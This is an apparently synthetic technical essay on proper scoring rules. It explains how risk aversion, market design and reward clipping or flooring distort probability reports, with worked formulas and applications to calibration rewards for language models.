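# Reward Clipping, Risk Aversion and Proper Scoring Rules: Keeping Probability Reports Truthful

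## Proper scoring rules and the assumption of risk neutrality

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast by assigning a number based on the stated probability and whether the event happened. Meteorologists were the first to need one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with first looking, in 1950, for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Economists later used scoring rules to pay people for stating their beliefs, and the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use them to evaluate forecasts. In the last few years, AI developers have also begun to use them as training rewards for language models.

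Proper scoring rules are attractive because an honest probability earns the best score on average. This guarantees honest reports only from a reporter that maximises its average score.

### Reports and beliefs

For a yes/no event, y = 1 if it happens and y = 0 if it doesn't. The report q is the probability the reporter states, and the belief p is the probability the reporter holds. For a language model, "belief" needs a looser definition. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable one, which is the best forecast that the model's available evidence supports. *AlphaBet* trains a model that searches for news and then forecasts, and splits the model's shortfall into an information gap (evidence it failed to find) and a reporting gap (the distance between what its evidence supports and what it states). Honesty here concerns the reporting gap.

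A scoring rule is a function S(q, y), with higher scores better. Much of the recent literature writes scores as losses to minimise, which only flips the sign. A reporter with belief p who states q expects to score

p·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·S(q, 0).

The rule is proper if, whatever p is, no report does better than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. It pays 1 if the report was on the correct side of one half and 0 otherwise. With a belief of 0.75, the honest report is optimal, but 0.6 and 0.9 are equally good, so the rule cannot recover the probability.

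Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose a reporter believes an event has probability p and reports q. She earns q if the event happens and 1 − q if it doesn't. Her expected score is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q, which is linear in q, so with a belief of 0.6 she should report 1. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses this "linear score" as an intuitively appealing rule that is not proper.

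### The quadratic and log scores

The quadratic score, or Brier score, is

S(q, y) = −(q − y)².

If a reporter believes an event has probability p and reports q, the expected quadratic score is −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². Its derivative with respect to q is 2p(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)q, which simplifies to 2(p − q). This is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the honest report, q = p, is the unique maximum. The expected score can also be written as −p(1 − p) − (q − p)², where the first term doesn't depend on the report and the second subtracts the square of the misreport. A misreport of 0.1 therefore lowers the expected score by only 0.01. Because the expected score changes so little near the maximum, a modest distortion elsewhere in the payment can move the report a long way.

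(With several possible outcomes the quadratic score sums the squared distances over all of them. Applied to a yes/no event this doubles the figure, which is worth knowing when comparing published numbers.)

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened: ln q if the event occurs and ln(1 − q) if not. The expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), with derivative

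p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / [q(1 − q)].

Again the slope changes sign only at q = p. The two scores differ for reports near 0 or 1. The worst possible quadratic score is −1, whereas a report of 0.01 for an event that happens has a log score of −4.6, a report of 0.001 has −6.9, and a report of 0 has minus infinity. Maximising the log score over a data set is the same as maximum likelihood estimation.

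### What all proper rules have in common

Leonard Savage's representation, which Gneiting and Raftery put in rigorous form, covers essentially every proper rule for a yes/no event:

S(q, y) = G(q) + G′(q)(y − q),

where G is a convex function on the interval from 0 to 1 and G′ is its slope (at a kink, any slope between the left and right ones will do). To see why this works, average over the outcome, which replaces y by p. The expected score of report q is then G(q) + G′(q)(p − q): the height, at p, of the line that touches G at q. A convex curve never falls below its tangent lines, so no report can earn more than G(p), and the honest report earns exactly that. If G is strictly convex the honest report is the only one that does. For the quadratic score G(p) is −p(1 − p), and for the log score it is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

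Adding a constant to a proper score, or multiplying it by a positive constant, does not change the best report. Waghmare and Ziegel note that adding a term that depends only on the outcome does not change it either, because the reporter cannot influence that term.

Other transformations may not keep a scoring rule proper, even when they preserve the order of scores. For example, taking the square root of the Brier loss changes the score to −|q − y|, which is the linear score minus 1. The reporter with a belief of 0.6 should then again report 1.

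The skill score divides a forecaster's improvement over some baseline by the largest improvement possible. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calls it proper, arguing that a linear function of a proper score is proper, while Gneiting and Raftery call skill scores generally improper. Which is right depends on the baseline. A baseline that always reports 0.5 has a Brier loss of 0.25 whatever happens, so dividing by it keeps the score proper. The usual baseline is a historical frequency, whose score depends on the outcomes, so the divisor is not constant. For the Brier skill score, though, the gain from misreporting fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

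### Risk neutrality

A reporter who ranks uncertain payments by their expected value alone is risk neutral. All the derivations above assume one.

Liu and Saona show what goes wrong when a forecaster is not risk neutral, using the example of an investor who pays an analyst to forecast whether a project will succeed. The payment is 100[1 − (r − x)²], where r is the reported probability of success and x is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is the quadratic score, rescaled and shifted. Suppose the analyst believes the probability of success is 0.75.

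| Report | Paid on success | Paid on failure | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (honest) | 93.75 | 43.75 | 81.25 |
| 0.50 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

A risk-neutral analyst reports 0.75, but one who is risk-averse enough will give up 6.25 in expected payment to avoid the chance of receiving only 43.75.

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function u, which assigns a value to each amount of money. The reporter maximises expected utility, p·u(S(q, 1)) + (1 − p)·u(S(q, 0)), rather than the expected payment. She is risk averse if u is concave, meaning each extra unit of money adds less than the last, risk seeking if u is convex, and risk neutral if u is linear. Liu and Saona use exponential utility, u(z) = −e^(−θz), where a larger θ means greater risk aversion. In their example, the reporter prefers a certain payment of 75 to reporting honestly once θ exceeds roughly 0.023 per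 unit of payment.

The comparison with 0.5 understates the problem, though, because the analyst can choose any report in between. At θ = 0.02 she still prefers 0.75 to 0.5, but her best report is about 0.64. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that under the standard scores, if a reporter's belief is strictly between one half and 1, any risk aversion, however slight, puts her best report strictly between one half and that belief. More risk aversion moves it closer to one half. They also derive a formula for the distorted report, in which marginal utility reweights the belief.

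Risk aversion also makes the report depend on the size of the payments. Doubling all payments doesn't change a risk-neutral reporter's best report, but under exponential utility it has the same effect as doubling the risk-aversion parameter θ. An experimenter who raises the stakes to encourage careful answers therefore gets reports shaded further towards one half. Adding a flat fee doesn't change the report under exponential utility, but it can under most other utility functions.

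### Scores as training rewards

When developers train a language model on a score, an optimisation algorithm takes the place of the paid reporter. In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that a language model is itself the policy, and its actions are the next tokens, or pieces of text. The reward is a number attached to a finished answer. A policy-gradient method samples answers and adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable.

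A method that maximizes expected reward is risk neutral by construction. When the reward is an unmodified proper score, the optimal report is the honest one.

Developers came to this by way of a cruder reward. In what Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as the newest type of post-training, a model earns a reward for answers that a program can verify, typically 1 if correct and 0 if not. A lucky guess then earns as much as a sound derivation, and Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, argue that this encourages overconfident guessing. Their method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), has the model state both an answer and a confidence q in it. The reward is

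c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being correct, honest confidence earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This rises with p, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer whose failure is easier to predict. The log score offers no such protection: an honest coin-flip answer earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded score.

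### Calibration and its measures

Nobody can observe a belief directly, so checks on honesty start from calibration, which means that about 70% of the events given a probability of 0.7 should happen. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups the reports into bins, often ten, and measures the gap in each bin between the average report and the share of events that happened. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of reports in each bin, and a perfect score is zero.

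On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Damani and colleagues got an ECE of 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with the correctness reward alone, at nearly the same accuracy (62.1% and 63.0%). On mathematics problems, the ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward alone. RLCR's average ECE was still 0.21 on six question sets unlike the training data. A proper reward determines which report is optimal, but training may end well short of that report.

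Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) make the same point with a cleaner comparison in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained the same model on news forecasting questions separately with each of five strictly proper scores, keeping the rest of the set-up fixed. Expected calibration error (ECE) on 965 held-out questions ranged from 0.043 for the log score to 0.095 for a score that concentrates on reports near one half. The main comparison used one training run per score, so the exact ranking is somewhat uncertain.

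ECE has a blind spot. In those held-out questions 28.5% of the events happened, and a forecaster who answered 0.285 every time would have had an ECE of zero while telling nobody anything. A decomposition from 1973 by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, which *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) sets out, separates the two qualities:

average Brier loss = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between the reports in a bin and the frequency of the event there, so despite its name, lower is better. Resolution measures how far the bin frequencies spread around the overall frequency, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. The constant forecaster has perfect reliability, no resolution and a Brier loss of 0.204. Turtel and colleagues' log-trained model had a lower loss, 0.165, even though its ECE was imperfect.

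Separating reliability from resolution helps diagnose distorted reports. If some step in the payment pushes every belief towards one half by the same smooth formula, events that differed in belief still differ in report, so resolution is preserved but reliability gets worse. However, poor reliability does not prove misreporting. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices judged whether images of blood cells showed cancer. In a first phase that did not affect any bonus, almost half their reports were at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, although they classified only about 70% of the cells correctly. Overconfidence would explain this pattern without any misreporting.

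### The task

Anyone relying on a proper score has to list every step between the score and the quantity that the reporter or training algorithm maximises, and work out which report each step makes optimal. They then have to remove or correct for the harmful steps and check the resulting reports against outcomes. For a paid forecaster, the steps might include a minimum payment, a prize for the top scorer and her own utility for money. In the training runs of Turtel and colleagues, the steps are a limit that keeps reports between 0.001 and 0.999, a fixed penalty for unreadable answers, and the subtraction of the average reward among eight answers to the same question. To keep the objective tied to the score, they left out two other common steps, dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards and penalising drift from the original model.

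## How to predict the report that a nonlinear objective produces

Suppose a reporter maximises the expected value of u(S), where S is a strictly proper score and u is an increasing function. This function might be a paid forecaster's utility for money, or a function that a developer applies to a model's reward before training on it. In most cases, one equation gives the best report. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, and Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller both derive it for risk-averse forecasters, but the derivation also applies to models.

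### The reweighting formula

For a yes/no event, let S₁ be the score if the event happens and S₀ the score if it doesn't. Both depend on the report q. The reporter maximises p·u(S₁) + (1 − p)·u(S₀), and at a maximum strictly between 0 and 1 the derivative with respect to q is zero:

p·u′(S₁)·S₁′ + (1 − p)·u′(S₀)·S₀′ = 0.

Compare a risk-neutral reporter with some other belief w. Her condition is w·S₁′ + (1 − w)·S₀′ = 0, and because the score is proper, its solution is q = w. The two conditions coincide when w and 1 − w are in the same ratio as p·u′(S₁) and (1 − p)·u′(S₀). The best report under u is therefore

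q = p·u′(S₁) / [p·u′(S₁) + (1 − p)·u′(S₀)].

With several outcomes, qᵢ is proportional to pᵢ·u′(Sᵢ), and dividing by the total makes the reports sum to 1.

The quantities on the right are the effective probabilities. Each is the reporter's belief in an outcome, weighted by how much one more point of score is worth to her in that outcome. She reports these instead of her beliefs. If an extra point is worth twice as much to her when the event doesn't happen as when it does, she gives the same report as a risk-neutral person whose odds against the event are twice hers.

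It is often easier to work with odds:

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × u′(S₁)/u′(S₀).

The scores on the right depend on q, so finding the report usually takes a numerical search. Calculating the belief behind a known report takes only arithmetic, and the corrections for a known risk attitude rely on this calculation.

The equation gives the best report, but people may not find it. Bickel doubts that anyone could work it out reliably without a computer. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller allow for forecasters who are more honest than is in their own interest, so their reports look like those of less risk-averse people. Some training objectives, such as risk-sensitive ones, reweight outcomes without applying a fixed function to each score. Ye and colleagues show that a common normalisation step in model training also shifts the report that a proper score rewards.

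### Risk aversion and yes/no events

If u is concave, u′ falls as the score rises. When the score treats the two outcomes alike, a report above one half makes S₁ larger than S₀, so u′(S₁) is smaller than u′(S₀) and the odds of the report are lower than the odds of the belief. This explains the pull towards one half described earlier, which is stronger for a reporter whose absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, is higher at every payment. The reporter still reports beliefs of exactly 0, one half and 1 truthfully.

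Risk aversion moves the report towards one half here only because a report of one half earns the same score whatever happens. If a different report had this property, risk aversion would move the report towards that one instead.

Exponential utility, u(S) = −e^(−aS), gives the simplest results. Marginal utility is then proportional to e^(−aS), and taking logarithms of the odds gives

logit q = logit p − a(S₁ − S₀),

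where logit q means ln[q/(1 − q)], the log-odds of q.

For the log score multiplied by b, the gap S₁ − S₀ is b·logit q, so the equation has an exact solution:

logit q = logit p / (1 + ab).

When ab = 1, the reported log-odds are half the log-odds of the belief, so the reported odds are the square root of the believed odds. A reporter who believes 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, reports odds of 3 to 1, or 0.75.

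For the quadratic score on a scale from 0 to 1, S = 1 − (q − y)², the gap is 2q − 1. With a = 2 the report solves

logit q = logit p − 2(2q − 1).

The analyst in Liu and Saona's example has a belief of 0.75, whose log-odds are 1.099, and a coefficient of 0.02 per unit of payment. Liu and Saona point out that the coefficient depends on the unit of money, and that the relevant quantity is the coefficient times the range of payments, here 0.02 × 100 = 2. At q = 0.63 the left side is 0.532 and the right side is 0.579, so the report should be higher. At q = 0.64 they are 0.575 and 0.539, so it should be lower. The solution is q = 0.636.

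The table gives the best reports for four beliefs. The last two columns reverse the sign of a, which makes the reporter risk seeking.

| Belief | Log score, ab = 1 | Quadratic, a = 2 | Log score, ab = −0.5 | Quadratic, a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.9999 | 0.996 |

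The size of these distortions depends on the forecaster's risk tolerance, which is 1/a. Bickel scales each score so that full confidence in the right answer earns one point and an even split earns nothing. With a tolerance of one point, the largest distortion is about 0.20. With a tolerance of ten points it is under 0.04, and Bickel concludes that the problem is minor in many situations. The log score usually distorts least in these comparisons, although Bickel found a scaling, which he considers artificial, under which it loses that advantage. Distortions can be larger under other assumptions. Bickel cites a 1971 calculation by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler in which a forecaster with quadratic utility and a belief of 0.9 should report about 0.64.

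Bland (2026), in *Estimating some risk preferences to make better decisions*, measured the risk-aversion coefficients of two entrants in a football tipping contest, himself and Tony Corke. The contest pays 1 + log₂ q points if the predicted team wins and 1 + log₂(1 − q) if it loses, which is the log score with b = 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. From 80 choices by each entrant between lotteries over contest points, the estimated coefficients were 0.26 for Bland and −0.08 for Corke. Under the log-odds rule, Bland should report a belief of 0.80 as 0.73, and Corke should report it as 0.83. The estimates are imprecise (standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.11), so truthful reporting could still be best for either of them. Bland also expects his own coefficient to change during the season, because a leader wants to protect the lead and someone far behind has reason to gamble.

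Shading can also hide other errors. In an experiment by Thomas Palfrey and Stephanie Wang, subjects predicted moves in a game, and their reports looked better calibrated under the quadratic and log scores than under the linear score. This could mean that proper scores improve forecasts, but Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller offer another explanation. Subjects may overreact to recent moves, and risk aversion may then shade their reports back towards one half, concealing part of the overreaction. They add that a reporter with logarithmic utility would be honest under the *linear* score, since her utility turns payments of q and 1 − q into the log score.

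### Risk seeking, and where the formula fails

A convex u puts more weight on the outcome with the higher score, so the reporter exaggerates. With the log score and u(S) = e^(cS), the log-odds of the report equal the log-odds of the belief divided by 1 − bc. At bc = 0.5 the log-odds double, so a belief of 0.75 becomes a report of 0.90.

The objective is p·q^(bc) + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(bc). At bc = 1 this is the expected linear score, so any belief above one half leads to a report of 1 and any belief below it to a report of 0. The same happens for larger values of bc, even though setting the derivative to zero still gives a solution. With bc = 2 and a belief of 0.75, that solution is 0.25, which is the worst possible report. Setting the derivative to zero can find a minimum as well as a maximum, so when u is convex it is necessary to check the second derivative and both endpoints.

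Bickel gives a condition that rules this problem out: in each outcome, u″/u′ must be smaller than −S″/(S′)². For the log score with exponential utility this is bc < 1. (The accompanying text asks for a forecaster who is "sufficiently risk preferring", but the inequality limits how risk seeking she can be.)

The slope of the quadratic score in the favoured outcome falls to zero as the report approaches 1, so under this exponential utility an uncertain reporter never reports certainty. But when c exceeds 2, the report jumps as the belief crosses one half. At c = 3 it jumps from about 0.07 to about 0.93, and no belief produces a report between those values.

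Taking the square root of the Brier loss, as in the earlier example, is also a convex transformation of the score. The ratio u′(S₁)/u′(S₀) is then q/(1 − q), which cancels the left side of the odds equation and leaves p = 1 − p. There is therefore no interior solution unless the belief p is one half.

A kink in u causes a different failure because u has no single slope there. Suppose a reporter under the quadratic score treats 0.75, the payment that a report of one half guarantees, as par, and counts each point below par twice as heavily as each point above it. For reports above one half, the effective probability is p/[p + 2(1 − p)]. A belief of 0.75 gives a report of 0.6. A belief of 0.6 gives 0.43, which contradicts the assumption that the report is above one half, and assuming a report below one half also leads to a contradiction. The best report is exactly one half for every belief from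 one third to two thirds, so no later correction can recover these beliefs from the reports. A clip on the reward also has a kink, with a slope of zero on one side.

### More than two outcomes

With several outcomes, risk aversion compresses the ratios between probabilities. If outcome i is more likely than outcome j, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that

pᵢ/pⱼ > qᵢ/qⱼ > 1.

The reporter keeps the outcomes in the right order but understates how much they differ.

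A reported probability can move past the uniform value, 1/n, and not just towards it. Their example has beliefs of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65, the log score, and exponential utility with a coefficient of 1. Each report is then proportional to the square root of the belief, which gives 0.347, 0.142 and 0.511. The first belief is below one third, but its report is above one third. The reporter takes so much probability away from the most likely outcome that both of the others gain.

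How an elicitor divides up the possibilities therefore affects the answers. Someone who considers three outcomes equally likely reports one third for each when asked about all three. If she is asked only whether the first will happen, her odds are 1 to 2, and she reports 0.41 under the same score and utility. Her answers to three separate yes/no questions would add up to 1.24. But someone with beliefs of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 truthfully reports 0.5 for the first outcome in a yes/no question and reports 0.41 in the three-way question. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller conclude that neither finer nor coarser questions are better in general.

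Reports like these can lead to bad decisions, and not merely cautious ones. One prospect first-order stochastically dominates another if its chance of paying at least any given amount is never lower and is sometimes higher. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose it. Suppose a project pays the same amount for a large or a modest success and nothing for a failure, and a firm asks a forecaster about two versions of it:

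| | Large success | Modest success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, belief | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Version A, report | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Version B, belief | 0.68 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Version B, report | 0.59 | 0 | 0.41 |

Version B is less likely to fail, but a firm that takes the reports at face value chooses version A. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that such mistakes are possible for any strictly risk-averse forecaster under the standard scores. These mistakes cannot happen with a yes/no event, because the report always rises with the belief.

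### Stakes and flat fees

Larger payments increase shading under exponential utility, but not under every utility function. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that the effect of multiplying all payments depends on relative risk aversion, −x·u″(x)/u′(x), where x is the payment. If relative risk aversion rises with x, larger payments increase shading. If it falls, they reduce shading, and if it is constant, as with logarithmic utility, they have no effect. The effect of a flat fee depends in the same way on absolute risk aversion, so a fee reduces shading for someone whose absolute risk aversion falls as she gets richer.

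If a reporter has logarithmic utility, a fee moves her best report closer to her belief. Under the quadratic score from 0 to 1, with a belief of 0.75 and utility equal to the logarithm of the payment alone, her best report is 0.66. With a fee of 1, equal to the highest possible score, it is 0.70, and with a fee of 10 it is 0.74. Existing savings have the same effect as a fee if she counts them, so small experimental payments should then hardly distort her report. But people often evaluate a gamble in isolation, and Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller cite experiments in which subjects were markedly risk averse over small sums.

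Bickel describes a 1973 experiment by Jensen and Peterson in which the choice between the quadratic, spherical and log scores made little difference, but steeper payments tended to lower the probability that subjects gave to the most likely answer.

### Risk-averse traders in market scoring rules

A market scoring rule uses a proper score to run a prediction market. The market maker posts an initial probability, and traders take turns changing it. A trader who changes it from r to q receives S(q, y) − S(r, y) once the outcome y is known. This is the improvement in the score, and it is negative if the change made the forecast worse. In practice, traders usually buy and sell shares that pay out if the event happens, and the price of a share is the posted probability. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which studies AI agents trading under the log version, states the standard result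 that a risk-neutral trader who considers only the current trade moves the price to her belief.

The subtracted term, S(r, y), depends on the outcome but not on the trader's report, so it is harmless under risk neutrality. With risk aversion it moves the safe report. Leaving the price alone pays zero whatever happens, so a risk-averse trader stops somewhere between the current price and her belief. For the log score multiplied by b, with exponential utility, the stopping point is a weighted average:

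logit q = (logit p + ab·logit r) / (1 + ab).

*Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues, 2014) proves this for a much wider class of markets. If the price is 0.9, a trader who believes 0.5 and has ab = 1 moves it only to 0.75, so here risk aversion keeps the report away from one half. Trading again doesn't bring the price closer to her belief, because the shares she already holds make her act as though her belief were equal to the new price.

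The multiplier b sets the market's liquidity. Moving the price by a given amount takes more shares in a more liquid market, so the trader has more money at risk. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller remark that liquidity may therefore worsen shading, depending on the traders' risk attitudes. Karimi and Dimitrov, in *On the Road to Making Science of “Art”*, prove that it does for every concave utility function. The results are compatible because raising b in a market makes both gains and losses larger, whereas raising payments that are all positive also makes the reporter richer in every outcome, and for some people the extra wealth offsets the extra risk.

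Karimi and Dimitrov suggest choosing the largest b that keeps the worst distortion within a limit and the market maker's maximum loss, b·ln 2 for a yes/no event, within budget. They assume the most risk-averse trader has a coefficient of 0.0462 per dollar, the top of a published range for gambles of up to $100. The log-odds rule then gives the following results for a trader who believes the probability is 0.90 when the price is 0.50.

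| b | Greatest loss to the market maker | Price after the trade |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.69 | 0.89 |
| $10 | $6.93 | 0.82 |
| $100 | $69.31 | 0.60 |

A small b has its own cost, since minor trades then cause large swings in the price.

More traders reduce the distortion. Abernethy and colleagues derive the price at which traders with exponential utility and fixed beliefs stop trading. The log-odds of that price are a weighted average of the starting log-odds, with weight b, and each trader's log-odds, with weight 1/a. Twenty traders like the one in the table would move the price in the $100 market to 0.86, compared with 0.60 for one trader.

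Risk aversion is useful when traders disagree. Risk-neutral traders with fixed beliefs would each move the price to their own belief, so the final price would be the belief of whoever traded last, as Abernethy and colleagues observe. Risk-averse traders produce a price that combines their beliefs. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) finds that the price converges to a geometric mean of risk-adjusted beliefs when all traders have exponential utility, and that it may not converge if a trader is risk neutral.

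## Clipping and squashing the score

Many training systems limit a reward before learning from it. Clipping replaces any value outside a range with the nearest value inside it, and squashing passes the reward through a smooth curve that compresses large values. Neither gives a better score a lower reward, but both can change which probability report has the highest expected reward.

### Why developers limit rewards

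Reward clipping was common in game-playing systems before developers trained language models on probability scores. DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari video games, clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, explain that clipping let the same training settings work for games with very different scoring scales. A point in Pong is worth 1 and a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man is worth up to 1,600, but DQN counted both as 1. Since most non-zero rewards in these games lie outside the range, DQN was in effect maximising the number of times it scored rather than its total points.

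*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen et al., 2018) describes the other motive for clipping, which is stability. Training can diverge when the values a system learns from vary too much. The paper illustrates the drawback of clipping with a bowling game of one throw. After clipping, hitting one pin gets the same reward as hitting all ten, so any throw that hits a pin is optimal. In the full Atari bowling game, Rainbow, a leading system that used clipping, averaged 30 points, while random play averaged 35. The paper's own agent, trained without clipping, averaged 216, but it also learned from an expert's games, so clipping may explain only part of the gap.

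(Algorithms such as GRPO also clip the ratio between a model's new and old probabilities for a piece of text, but that is a different operation, which limits the size of each update.)

The usual reason to limit a probability score is that the log score has no lower bound. A single report of 0 for an event that happens makes the average log score of a whole batch minus infinity. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) draws on experience with an app that trains people to forecast. Greenberg wants a lower bound on people's scores too, so that one terrible prediction doesn't make the rest of a user's predictions irrelevant.

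Either flooring the score or clamping the report limits the worst possible score. Flooring replaces every score below the limit with the limit. Clamping moves any report outside an allowed range, such as 0.01 to 0.99, to the nearest end of that range before scoring. Flooring at ln 0.01 and clamping to that range both make the worst possible log score −4.6, but only clamping keeps honest reporting optimal.

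### Flooring the log score

The floored log score is ln max(r, ε), where r is the probability the reporter gave to what happened and ε is the floor probability. Ye and colleagues prove that it is improper by comparing two reports. Suppose the reporter believes an event has probability p, which is below ε. If the event happens, an honest report and a report of 0 both score ln ε. If it doesn't happen, the honest report scores ln(1 − p), which is slightly negative, and the report of 0 scores 0. The report of 0 therefore scores higher by −(1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average.

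The proof needs only one counterexample, but the affected range extends well above ε. For a belief between ε and one half, the honest report earns −H(p) on average, where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of the belief. A report of 0 earns p ln ε. Reporting 0 is therefore better whenever

H(p) > p·|ln ε|.

For a low belief, the best report is either the honest one or 0, because honesty is best among reports that the floor doesn't affect and 0 is best among reports below ε. When the floor is small, reporting 0 beats honesty for beliefs below about 2.7 times ε. Likewise, reporting 1 beats honesty for beliefs close enough to 1.

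| Floor probability ε | Lowest score | Beliefs reported as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.91 | below 0.0027 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | below 0.027 |
| 0.05 | −3.00 | below 0.13 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | below 0.24 |
| 0.25 or more | −1.39 or higher | below 0.5 |

The last row covers the clip that the Atari systems used. The log score is never positive, so clipping it to the range from −1 to 1 only sets a floor at −1, or ε = 0.37. The model then scores best by reporting 0 for any belief below one half and 1 for any belief above it. The reward tests whether the forecast was on the right side and gives the model no incentive to report an intermediate probability.

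With several outcomes, small distortions can add up. Suppose the floor is 0.01 and a reporter believes the leading outcome has a probability of 0.86 and seven others have 0.02 each. She maximizes her expected score by reporting 1 for the leading outcome and 0 for the rest. Her expected score is then 0.03 higher than if she had reported truthfully, but she has claimed certainty while believing she has a 14% chance of being wrong.

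Training may not lead a model to these dishonest reports. With a floor of 0.01 and a belief of 0.02, the expected score has a peak at a report of 0.02 and a slightly higher one at 0, with a shallow dip between them. A model that starts near the honest report and changes it in small steps could stay near 0.02. For beliefs below 0.01 there is no dip, and the expected score keeps rising as the report falls to 0.

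Ye and colleagues applied a floor of 0.001 in their log-score runs, which should affect only very small probabilities. They trained their main model on the negative Brier score, which needs no floor.

Payments to people have the same flaw if they cannot be negative. Suppose an experimenter pays $10 plus $2 times the log score and pays nothing when this sum is negative. This puts the floor at a log score of −5, so a risk-neutral participant should report any belief below about 0.018 as 0.

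### Flooring the quadratic score

A floor can also make a bounded score improper. Suppose the quadratic score for a yes/no event, −(q − y)², is floored at −f, so that any lower score becomes −f. If the event has probability p, a report of 0 now averages −pf. An honest report averages −p(1 − p) if the floor doesn't affect it, so reporting 0 is better when p is below 1 − f. With a floor at −0.9, a forecaster whose belief is below 0.1 does best to report 0. With a floor at −0.5 or higher, the only belief strictly between 0 and 1 for which an honest report can be best is exactly one half.

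A floor does little harm if it rarely takes effect. *LLM eBay* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to protect sellers in a proposed marketplace for fine-tuned language models. A seller reports a model's writing style as a vector of numbers, and the platform makes its own measurement of the style from text the model generates. For each sale, the seller receives the posted price plus an adjustment, based on a quadratic score, for how well the report matches the measurement. The measurement is noisy, so an honest seller could get a very low score by chance. With the default settings, the floor limits the loss to 12% of the posted price.

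In simulations by Shen and colleagues, an honest seller's score for style vectors of length 1 averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The floor is at −0.2, four standard deviations below the average, so an honest seller almost never reaches it. They prove that misreporting is still penalized with the floor in place, up to a bounded error. Yes/no forecasts are a harder case because the outcome itself, rather than rare measurement noise, can push the score to the floor. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.02 can reach the floor only if the event happens, but that possibility is the only reason not to report 0.

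### Clamping the report

Suppose a developer clamps reports to the range from 0.01 to 0.99 before applying the log score, and a reporter considers lowering her report from 0.01 to 0. If the event happens, she scores −4.61 either way, as she would with a floor on the score. If it doesn't happen, lowering her report would raise a floored score from −0.01 to 0, but the clamped score stays at −0.01, so she gains nothing by claiming certainty.

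Honest reporting remains optimal under clamping, which scores any report outside the range as if it were the nearest edge. Under a strictly proper score for a yes/no event, the expected score rises as the report moves towards the belief from either side. The best available score is therefore that of the belief itself or, if the belief lies outside the range, that of the nearest edge. An honest report always earns this score. For a belief of 0.003, however, every report from 0 to 0.01 earns it too, so the rule is proper but no longer strictly proper. Reports at the ends of the scale no longer reveal the exact belief, but a forecaster whose belief lies between the edges still does best only by reporting it.

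Clamping takes more care when there are more than two outcomes because the probabilities must sum to 1. For the log score, the developer can raise each small probability to the limit and scale the others down in proportion, repeating this if another falls below the limit. An honest report then still gets the best available expected score. Raising only the probability of the outcome that happened would have the same effect as putting a floor under the score.

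*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) describes training a language model to answer a question and then state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The training procedure converts this number to a probability q, clamps it to between 0.001 and 0.999, and rewards it with the log score, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. An answer in the wrong format earns −3, so the model cannot avoid a bad score by garbling its reply.

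Their printed formula does not match this description. It gives ln max(q, 0.001) for a correct answer and ln min(1 − q, 0.999) for a wrong one. The second expression limits the best score but not the worst, so full confidence in a wrong answer earns ln 0, or minus infinity. Since they trained on rewards between −1 and 1, some lower limit must have applied. A true clamp first moves the report q into the range to get q′, then gives ln q′ for a correct answer and ln(1 − q′) for a wrong one. Using ln max(1 − q, 0.001) for wrong answers instead would put a floor on both branches and make the score improper.

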